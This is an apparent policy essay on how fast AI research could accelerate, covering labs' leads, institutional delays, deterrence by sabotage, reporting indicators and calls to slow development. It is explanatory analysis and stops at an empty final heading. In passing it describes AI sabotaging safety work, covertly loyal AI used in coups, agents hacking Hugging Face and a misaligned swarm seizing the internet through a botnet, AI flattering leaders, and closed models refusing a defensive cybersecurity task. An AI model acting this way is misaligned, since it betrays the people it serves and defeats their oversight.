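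In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. In MacAskill's summary, a government might train an AI system to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then give it control of automated police and armed forces. The government would keep copies of the system in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same aims.

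On this view, people could decide later how to share resources in space, but during the window they might lose the chance to choose who makes that decision. MacAskill thinks it is likely that someone could reach lock-in escape velocity even now. He admits that very little in history has stayed fixed for long, but argues that future technology could remove the usual causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers, disloyal successors and pressure from rivals. Nobody has built most of that technology, so the historical record still deserves some weight. His argument matters most for decisions about who controls the most capable AI systems, and much less for ordinary regulation.

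People can make early decisions provisional. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. According to Forethought, this may have made the treaty possible. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft US bill with audit requirements that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Governments can also undo a decision quickly. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

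Forethought suggests other safeguards for deals about future wealth. The parties could agree that a later AI system may cancel the deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms. Governments could also stop anyone from signing away more than, say, 10% of their future claims. A cap might have helped in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, which made a few insiders extremely rich.

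Provisional decisions also have problems. When a deal comes up for renewal, whichever side has become stronger can demand better terms, so each may race to gain the advantage. Expiry dates set with an ordinary pace of change in mind could also come too late. If AI progress became ten times faster, a rule with a three-year life would stay in force through 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace before anyone had to reconsider it. It might be better to tie the review to what AI can do, although someone would have to measure that. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest something similar for space, with rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

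Some choices can't be provisional. A company can stop using a system, but it can't recall a copy that someone has stolen or that it has released for anyone to download.

### How long institutions take

The table compares some real or proposed delays with AI progress at its pace before AI began to speed it up. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the time limits for reporting serious incidents, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The 18-month delay is in a draft federal bill that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that another draft bill was formally introduced in the House of Representatives after seven weeks, which it calls fast for Congress on any subject.

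| Step | Time it takes | Old-pace progress at twofold speed | Old-pace progress at tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident in New York | 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |
| Report a serious incident in California | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Turn a draft into a formally introduced bill | 7 weeks | 3 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Carry out METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
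| Start most measures in the draft federal bill | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

The twofold column roughly matches Anthropic's current speed, at which incident reports would still be useful. At tenfold speed, New York's reports would still be useful, but the 15-day limit looks less adequate because a company could make five months' worth of progress before the authorities learned that something had gone wrong.

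An 11-week assessment is already slow enough to matter. Anthropic was still finishing new models while METR was working there. On 12 September, as ETV Bharat notes, its chief executive also called for the industry to slow down, almost eight weeks before METR published its findings. If progress were ten times faster, the company would make about two years' worth of progress, at today's pace, during an assessment of the same length. Assessors who stay inside the company all year would avoid much of this delay because they wouldn't have to start by learning how everything works.

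The 18-month delay is as long as the longest window Cotra suggested. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, most of its measures would start in mid-2028. Anthropic would have reached a tenfold pace a few months earlier, based on METR's main estimate and assuming the extra speed keeps doubling every five months. That projection could easily be wrong by a year or more, but it shows how little time there is to spare. The delay would do no harm if it ended before the window opened.

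Years of progress at the old pace are also an imperfect measure of urgency. At tenfold speed, software could improve by 15 years' worth in 18 months without 15 years' worth of new products reaching shops, offices and hospitals. An 18-month delay may therefore be tolerable for rules about those products, but it would be far too long for rules about how a company uses its own AI systems to build their successors.

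### Whether AI advice could speed up the decisions

AI that shortens the time for decisions might also help people make them faster. It could draft laws, check factual claims, forecast the effects of a policy and explain a technical dispute to a minister at any hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the agreement. Human diplomats can't forget on demand, and good deals sometimes fail because neither side wants to reveal what it knows. Chan and colleagues want governments to bring AI safely into policy work and to keep emergency plans ready for several kinds of extreme progress.

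Governments would have to prepare for this help too. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Leaders may also ignore good advice. They already choose many human advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and they might prefer an AI system that flatters them.

Even excellent advice speeds up only part of a decision. Suppose a law normally takes a year, with four months of research and drafting and eight months of consultation, bargaining and voting. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the law would still take eight months. If AI progress were ten times faster, those eight months would bring nearly seven years of progress at the old pace. AI might shorten the bargaining as well, but legislators would still have to understand what they were voting for. If they passed a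 thousand-page bill in an afternoon, they would be approving the AI system's judgement instead of using their own.

Consent takes time for the same reason. AI can explain a proposal to millions of people at once and sometimes change their minds. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a government could use AI in the same way to win support for almost anything. For their agreement to mean much, people need time to hear from opponents and talk to one another.

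Some delays are deliberate. Under a bill Anthropic drafted, the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a dangerous model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). AI could prepare both sides' arguments in minutes, but replacing the judge with AI to save more time would remove the check that the judge provides. Election calendars also cause delays. In October 2026, Congress was out of session until after the midterms, however urgent anyone thought AI legislation was.

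Trust in AI advisers may be the hardest thing to speed up. An adviser earns trust partly by making predictions that come true, and a prediction about next year takes a year to check. During an intelligence explosion, the system that made the prediction would be long out of date by then, and people would have to decide whether its successor deserved the same confidence. The choice Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, between slow checking and dangerous trust, also applies to advice about strategic decisions. AI will probably save the most time on questions whose answers people can check quickly, such as whether a draft law contradicts an existing one. It will save much less time on deciding whether to trust the next AI system with more power, because the adviser may be a copy of that system or have helped to build it.

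## How a lead over rivals changes the time available

A one-year window may not give anyone a year to decide, because a company that pauses development can lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. If a decision requires the leading company to pause, the time available depends on the size of its lead rather than the length of the window. Suppose the leader finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety work and needs five months to learn whether they are real. Its own systems won't get more dangerous during the pause, but a rival three months behind will catch up before the investigation ends, and the rival's choices will then matter at least as much as the leader's.

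### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead measured in months is easy to interpret while everyone moves at the same pace. Once the leader speeds up, the amount of progress separating it from its rivals also matters.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when it automates its research and becomes ten times as fast. Over the next three months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Its rival, which hasn't yet accelerated, makes three months of progress and reaches the point where the leader automated. The gap has grown from three months to 30, measured at the old pace.

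If the rival then automates its own research and follows the same path, it will reach each stage three months after the leader did, and the gap will stay at 30 months of progress. The table compares this with other things the rival might do. Gaps are in months of progress at the old pace, and the last column starts six months after the leader speeds up.

| What the rival does | Gap after three months | Gap after six months | How long the leader could then stop before the rival drew level |
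|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 30 | 57 | 57 months |
| Follows the same path three months later | 30 | 30 | 3 months |
| Copies each advance one month late | 10 | 10 | 1 month |
| Steals the leader's systems after three months, then goes a third as fast | 0 | 20 | 6 months |
| Steals them after three months, then goes just as fast | 0 | 0 | No time |

All five cases begin with a three-month lead, but the time the leader could safely stop for ranges from zero to almost five years. A government can therefore infer very little about how long it has from the size of the lead alone.

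If the leader stops, a rival that can only copy its systems will catch up but can't overtake it. However, if a copied system can do AI research itself, the rival can use it to keep advancing without the leader.

The table is based on a single jump to a constant tenfold pace. If the pace keeps rising, a lead that stays at three months represents more and more progress. At the roughly twofold pace that METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the old pace.

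### Spending the lead or extending it

A leader can use up its lead gradually. If progress is running at tenfold speed and its rival is three months behind, the leader could stop for three months, run at half speed for six, or slow by a fifth for 15. Each choice uses up the same 30 months of progress, but the last would extend beyond a one-year window. Slowing down might use up less of the lead than this, since moving a fifth of the AI researchers to safety work would slow progress by less than a fifth if compute is the main constraint.

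Ajeya Cotra worried that companies with close competitors would put almost none of their AI researchers on safety. By this arithmetic, a company with a three-month lead could put far more of them on safety, but a two-week lead would be too short, because the same 20% sacrifice would use it up in about two and a half months.

The leader might prefer to extend its lead now and use it later. That works if the rival stays at the old pace, because each month at tenfold speed adds nine months of progress to the gap. If the rival follows the same path, racing ahead adds no time to the lead, and the leader eventually stops with more capable and possibly more dangerous systems. Waiting may still make sense, because later systems could do more useful safety research and would make the dangers clearer. But the same reasoning will apply next month, so a company that always accepts it will never stop.

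A company that slows down alone bears the full loss, while someone else may build dangerous AI only slightly later. Slowing down does more good if the company uses the time to develop a safety method that its rivals adopt, or if those rivals agree to slow down too.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a "critical" risk threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. By 1 September, OpenAI was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Both companies were then preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so a long delay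 could have worried investors.

However, OpenAI had slowed a release, which reduces sales but doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research. Delaying a model's development shrinks the lead more. Anthropic says it has done this at least once, by postponing part of a recent model's training to improve security. A spokesperson said in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Employees at leading companies told Mills that they feared executives would put profits first.

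### How large the leads are now

The best public evidence on leads comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese, so people often use them to judge how far China is behind the United States.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a fixed index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so estimates made a month apart can differ by a month even if neither side has changed its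 pace.

The gap appears to be larger in hacking. In October 2026, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3, scored about where closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two recent ranges overlap, so they don't show that the gap has started to grow again.

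Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two earlier estimates of the gap in general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes another, which Mozilla made from METR's time horizons. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to the others.

| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
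|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| General ability | December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka, in HeadTopics |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 23 October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The United States as a whole therefore has a longer lead than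 any one of its companies, but it can use that lead only if something makes them all slow down together.

These figures compare models that the public can use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said both companies had far more powerful models that they hadn't released. The sources are anonymous, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff already used heavily for coding and producing data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

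If an American company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese company publishes its best model immediately, a three-month gap between their public models means a six-month gap between their best models. But Chinese companies may also hold models back. Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have generally grown, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so a company may have a model for weeks before outsiders can test it. The true gap is probably larger than the public one at the moment, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

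Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, the public comparison would be almost useless for measuring the real lead, and rival governments would have to rely on spies and guesses.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Ord warns that AI systems that improve their successors would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. METR's time horizons rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months, which gives some idea of how far ahead a leader could be. A 30-month gap would give the leader's systems an enormous advantage in work such as finding flaws in a rival's software, where a better attacker can act immediately.

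The same advantage could shift power within a country. Davidson and colleagues note that the heads of a project far ahead of all others might use its AI to stage a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this argument. AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation, especially if its developers built it to obey one person.

Those loyalties might also be secret. A few people at an AI company could train a system to serve them while appearing to serve everyone, and that system could pass the same loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. If the armed forces later bought those successors, the conspirators would have AI systems loyal to them inside the military without having recruited anyone there. A small group might not need hidden loyalties if it had exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's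 at planning, hacking and persuasion.

A lead over rivals matters most for exclusive access. If several companies have similar systems, the targets of a coup can use one company's AI to detect and resist another's. A company that keeps its strongest models to itself preserves more of its lead, because rivals find it harder to copy what they can't use, but fewer people can then check what its leaders are doing. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems.

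Turning a lead into power over the whole world would be harder. A country 30 months behind in AI might still have nuclear missiles on submarines at sea. To remove that threat, the leading country would have to find every submarine or reliably intercept the missiles, which probably means building many sensors and interceptors as well as designing them. A lead large enough to overwhelm a rival's computer networks, or to let a company's executives threaten their own government, could still be too small to disarm another major power.

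### What keeps rivals close

Rivals have so far kept up surprisingly well. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, about ten weeks later. Interconnects ranked K3 close to the best American models and noted that Moonshot had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. K3 shows how close a smaller company can get in general ability. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking, and Barry's later estimate for hacking falls within Amodei's range.

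Companies can learn from published research, hire people who know how a competitor works, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation. In July the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation illicitly, and hinted at sanctions.

Open-weight models have stayed roughly two to six months behind the best closed models since 2024, but the same lag would matter more if AI progress sped up. If progress were ten times faster, rivals who stayed three months behind would be missing 30 months of progress at today's pace. They also couldn't use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to copy a model that a company kept entirely to itself.

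A rival could erase months of a lead overnight by stealing the leading company's models. A March 2024 report for the US State Department, described in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, concluded that attempts to steal models from leading AI companies would probably succeed without direct government help with security, if they hadn't already. The report relied partly on private comments from staff, and the companies have had more than two years since then to improve their defences.

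The thief would need chips to benefit fully from the theft. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With a seventh of the leader's research inputs and the λ of 0.6 that Tom Davidson uses, a country would progress about a third as fast. The slower of the two thieves in the table progresses at this rate. It starts level with the leader and is 20 months of progress behind three months later, so it would have to steal repeatedly to keep up. National totals are only a rough guide, because each country's rate of progress depends on how many chips it gives to its best project.

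Dependence on shared suppliers limits some leads more than others. The big American companies draw on many of the same chipmakers, so a better chip tends to help all of them. Export controls keep much of that benefit from China. According to Davidson and colleagues, if the leader's software stopped improving without more hardware, its suppliers would gain influence, and so might countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. The leader could wait years for new factories, and rivals might catch up in software in the meantime.

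A rival may also be dangerous to a leader even when it is far behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model was more than half a year behind in hacking, but that lag didn't make many of its potential targets any better defended. Defenders can also benefit from models that are behind. When Hugging Face was dealing with a cyberattack, closed models refused to help because of their safety rules, so it used a Chinese GLM model instead, according to @IT.

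These forces are strongest when progress is slow. If a leader went from automated research to a decisive advantage in six months, rivals would have little time to hire its staff or build factories. Theft is the main exception, and it may leave a leader with less time than it expects.

### Threats of sabotage

A government that can't catch up may try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's bid for dominance through AI as a threat to its own survival and would sabotage the project. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it might physically attack data centres or power plants.

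They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think it already describes relations between the major AI powers, because data centres are large, visible and hard to defend. Each side should therefore hesitate to race for superintelligence, knowing that the other would intervene. They want governments to stabilise this deterrence by stating what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

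The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several places. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas rivals would have to sabotage the leader before it gained its advantage, based on evidence that might be wrong. A company could automate its research inside its existing data centres, and in satellite images this would look much like serving customers. Unreleased models make the leader's progress even harder to judge. Gradual automation does too, because there may be no agreed point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance.

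Sabotage might also achieve too little. The leader could keep copies of its models in several places, spread its work across many data centres and use its own AI to strengthen its defences. A physical attack would do more damage, but bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. If the leader doubts that its rival would take that risk, it may go ahead.

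The threat still matters despite these objections. A government can fear sabotage without being certain of it, and covert attacks are cheaper and easier to deny than missiles. If research were moving at ten times its old pace, a leader whose work was shut down by an attack for a month would lose what used to be ten months of progress, and its three-month lead would shrink to two months. A rival that expected to lose everything otherwise could find such an attack well worth attempting.

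If both sides took the threat seriously and could see what the other was doing, they might both slow down, which would leave more time for decisions. Without good information, the threat would instead give the leader reason to hurry and hide its progress, and give the rival reason to attack early, before the leader's AI became good enough to stop the attack.

The rival would have to decide quickly. Suppose its spies took two months to confirm that the leader had automated its research, and its government took another month to choose a response. The leader would have made 30 months of progress by then. To avoid that delay, the rival's government would have to decide before the window opened what evidence would justify an attack. Officials might then have to act within days.

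## Whether the window could be seen coming and made longer

A warning that AI research is close to full automation would help governments only if it came early and they believed it. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on what such a warning might look like. Participants ranged from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing. But *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that such an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, because people with opposite expectations can each explain the same evidence.

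### Why rival theories fit the same data

The participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of them.

| Theory | What happens as AI takes over research | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way | People drop out of the research and AI far surpasses them |
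| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but improvements get too hard to find | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation | Progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people stay central |

At first, all four would look much the same. AI would take over more of the existing work, and researchers would say it made them faster. The rise in AI-written code at Anthropic, from a few per cent to more than 80%, is consistent with every row of the table.

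People on both sides can also explain evidence against their view. When the workshop met, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI learns to do another research task, the side that expects fast progress thinks the gain will speed up further automation, while the other side suspects that AI is using up the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and grade. The two sides could disagree in the same way about METR's finding that the best models still do badly at open-ended work.

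People should eventually be able to tell the theories apart by tracking both how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. In a fizzle, AI's share of the work would rise without a lasting increase in pace. If the pie is expanding, researchers would keep moving into new kinds of work. At Anthropic, AI's share has risen and the pace has roughly doubled, which is some evidence against an early fizzle but doesn't show which of the other three theories is right.

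The most informative evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering to conducting experiments, having ideas, and finally setting strategy. They suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one step to the next, because tests of strategy may show little progress until shortly before full automation. If AI took two years to get from engineering to experiments and one year to get from experiments to ideas, it might master strategy within another six months. But a forecast based on two intervals would be unreliable, and people would disagree about when AI had mastered each step.

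Companies usually use new models in their own research before releasing them, so research could accelerate enormously in secret. There might be few visible effects until the resulting systems started to act in the outside world. That could take a while, because AI that is brilliant at AI research may still need a lot of new data or trial and error before it can do much in medicine or manufacturing. Governments could use the delay, but only if they knew what was happening inside the companies.

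### What companies could report

Much of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion comes from outsiders not having companies' internal figures. To estimate r, researchers have had to count published papers and guess how OpenAI divides its spending. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they split research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Those figures would replace some of the weakest inputs to estimates of r, though they wouldn't settle its value.

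Sarma and colleagues name three more quantities that leading companies don't systematically report: how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The table lists these with other proposed indicators.

| Indicator | What a change might mean | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI does | Full automation is getting closer | AI may be doing the easiest work first | Chan and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues |
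| Compute for experiments that AI directs | Managers trust AI to choose what to test | The figure may help competitors | Sarma and colleagues |
| Improvements that come from AI's ideas | AI is taking over one of the last human tasks | People and AI often develop an idea together | Sarma and colleagues |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | Automation is speeding up progress | Estimates vary widely | Chan and colleagues |
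| Gap between internal and public models | A company is saving its best AI for research | It may have other reasons for the delay | Toner and colleagues |
| Layoffs of junior engineers while hiring scientists | A company expects to automate engineering first | Staffing may change too late to give a warning | Toner and colleagues |
| How often people review AI's work | Oversight is shrinking | AI may simply need less correction | Toner and colleagues |
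| Incidents involving internal systems | People may be losing control | Companies can report only what they notice | Chan and colleagues |

OpenAI's November survey about where the ideas behind its models came from shows that a company can collect at least some of this information. The figures are most useful as a series, because if a company starts counting only once progress seems alarming, nobody will be able to tell how much the pace has changed.

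In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Six months would cover a year's worth of progress at twice the old pace and five years' worth at ten times the old pace, when a company might pass through the whole window between two reports. It would be safer to also require a report whenever an indicator crosses a set level, such as when AI directs half of a company's experiments.

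### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publishing and reporting duties from January 2027. Neither law requires companies to disclose how much of their research AI does or how fast their algorithms are improving. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. By then, some companies may have automated most of their research.

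Much also depends on what a company puts in its framework. Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and has its own separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the SB 53 document contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If Calvin is right, the company could follow that document while handing more and more of its research to AI.

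The whistleblower protections may be the most useful part of SB 53 for early warning. Toner and colleagues note that most such protections elsewhere cover illegal conduct. But an employee who sees research accelerating dangerously may not be seeing anyone break the law. European rules may leave a different gap by not covering models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

Stricter rules could have drawbacks. Workshop participants with government experience said AI companies had been willing to share information informally, and legal requirements might lead companies to clear every disclosure with their lawyers. A list of indicators written into law could also go out of date. These are good reasons to let an agency revise the list, but weaker reasons to rely on voluntary disclosure. Companies have an incentive to publish whatever attracts investors, and they are most likely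 to stop sharing informally when the information becomes most valuable.

### Whether the public should see the reports

Ajeya Cotra prefers public reporting to reports that only the government sees. One argument for this is that many of those who would need time to prepare, such as hospitals, software companies and makers of protective equipment, are outside the government. Independent researchers may also notice a trend that officials miss. And a government may keep quiet if its leaders think they are winning a race and don't want voters to ask whether it should continue.

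Secret reports would also limit knowledge to the people best placed to abuse it. A president who was the only outsider to know that a company had automated its research could seek control of its systems before anyone else realised what those systems could do.

However, a public report might tell rivals which methods work, or persuade a foreign government that it must attack now. Toner and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to the government and more general information to the public. This would protect most commercial secrets, because a company could publish the share of its research that AI does without revealing how the AI does it. It would do less to calm a rival government, which might be alarmed by the share itself.

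### Amodei's call to slow down

An early warning doesn't make the window longer. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to lengthen it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He doesn't want them to stop training models.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his view. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

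He also explains why he didn't support a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He compares studying those models to running experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of what people could do with more time. It also implies that the best time to slow down is when AI is capable enough to be worth studying but not yet dangerous, but nobody knows how long that stage will last.

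His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

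Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but said the details still needed work. Musk qualified his support, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse, but the feedback loop would continue because it runs inside the companies.

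Governments were much less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves.

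In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but doesn't trust the AI industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can tell the public that a company has broken its promise, but can't make the company stop.

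### What has followed

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord commits companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the document leaves open whether these steps will become law. For now, nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

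None of the accord's four layers limits the speed of progress. The accord covers the first of Amodei's steps fairly well but leaves out most of the second. The White House also made a small start on the third that month by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators some access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has provided the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. This matters for any future limit on the speed of AI development, because an evaluator would need to see the research methods a company most wants to hide to know how fast that company could go.

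On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. The company had planned to begin pre-training, the first stage of training, in November and would now wait until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. He called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

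The delay is evidence that a leading company will give up some time. It postpones one round of the feedback loop, but Anthropic's researchers and AI agents can keep working with the models they already have, so it probably slows progress by less than six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by about 16% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its stock market debut raised $81 billion. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

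A voluntary delay is also easy to abandon. Calvin also complains that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei himself doesn't want anyone to rely on self-regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and set rules for pacing development more generally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

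### How a speed limit might work

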